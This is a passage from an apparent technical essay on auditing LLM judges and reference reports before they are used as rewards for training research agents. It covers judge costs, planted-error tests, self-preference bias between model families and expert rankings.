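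This design has been useful for evaluation, but it would need some changes to work for training. Eight of the 17 systems beat the reference at most 4% of the time, so a weak policy would learn almost nothing from wins and losses. It would learn more from the difference between its point total and the reference's. The developer would also have to decide how much each quality counts, and pay for several judge calls per rollout. The citation check limits the cost by grouping all claims that cite the same page, so it opens each page only once.

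GPT-5 powered the system that wrote the references and was also one of the two judges, so a judge's preference for output from its own model family could still affect the depth scores.

### An audit before training

A developer can test a reference and a judge before spending money on training. First, a model from each of three families, such as Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, writes a reference for each of 100 training questions. Then a judge from each family scores the same reports against every reference.

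At the 2025 prices from Du and colleagues, one comparison costs $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, $0.37 with o3 and $0.47 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or $0.97 for all three. For each system tested, with one report per question, the cost is

100 questions × 3 references × $0.97 = $291.

A team today would use newer judges, so its costs would differ. It would also need several rollouts per question, because group-normalised training depends on how they rank against each other. The next table gives the cost of an audit with four rollouts per question and some further tests.

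| Part of the audit | Judge calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four rollouts on 100 questions, with every reference and judge | 3,600 | $1,164 |
| The same rollouts without a reference | 1,200 | $388 |
| One reference and the Gemini judge again, to measure noise | 400 | $52 |
| Planted errors on 20 questions | 720 | $233 |
| Better reports on 20 questions | 180 | $58 |
| Total | 6,100 | $1,895 |

The line without a reference uses the full price per call, although shorter prompts should cost less. The 300 references would add about $600 at $2 each. The judge calls cost about as much as those for 57 training updates of 256 rollouts each, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

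To plant the errors, the developer copies the references for 20 questions and replaces four true claims in each with plausible false ones. For each question, the developer also prepares two versions of a policy report that are identical except that one states the four true claims and the other repeats the false ones. Each judge scores both versions beside the original reference and beside the altered one.

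The clearest evidence against the anchor would be a reversal, where the judge scores the inaccurate version higher once the reference contains errors. For example, the accurate and inaccurate versions might score 48.4 and 46.7 beside the original reference, but 46.7 and 47.5 beside the altered one. The errors would then have turned the accurate version's 1.7-point lead into a 0.8-point deficit. If this happens consistently, the developer shouldn't let the judge use that kind of reference to assess facts. If the lead only shrinks, that is a lesser concern, but the errors could still change the order of rollouts that are close in quality.

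The better reports test whether the judge can recognise work that surpasses the reference. For each of 20 questions, experts choose or prepare a report that is clearly better than all three references. Some of these reports should also differ from the references in structure and argument, as Report B did. A judge choosing at random would prefer the better report on at least 15 of the 20 questions only about 2% of the time. If a judge falls short of 15 with a particular set of references, a policy that surpasses those references may get too little reward.

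Pairing every judge with every reference helps measure how much judges favor references from their own model family. Suppose references get an average total score of 8.3 from the judge in their own family and 7.9 from the other two. Across the whole table, each judge and each family counts equally in both averages, so a lenient judge or a strong set of references can't explain the gap. The gap would matter most under a pairwise reward. For a graded reward, the developer should check whether changing the reference alters the order of the four rollouts more than repeating the scoring with the same judge does. The developer can also add the style-rewrite test at this stage.

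Experts should rank the four rollouts on the same 20 questions, because a change in order doesn't show which order is right. If a judge agrees with the experts as well without a reference as with one, there is little reason to accept the reference's faults. But four rollouts give only 120 pairs over 20 questions, so the margin of error is at least eight percentage points. The audit could detect a large effect, but not one as small as the 4.8-point difference that Du and colleagues found.

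Expert time is the largest cost. Reading four rollouts, three references and one better report for each of the 20 questions takes 80 to 160 hours, or $3,200 to $6,400 at $40 an hour. A team that can't afford this should keep the planted-error test, because the developer already knows which version is correct. Repeating the test with new rollouts during training costs $233, and the team should do so whenever it replaces the anchor or changes the judge panel.
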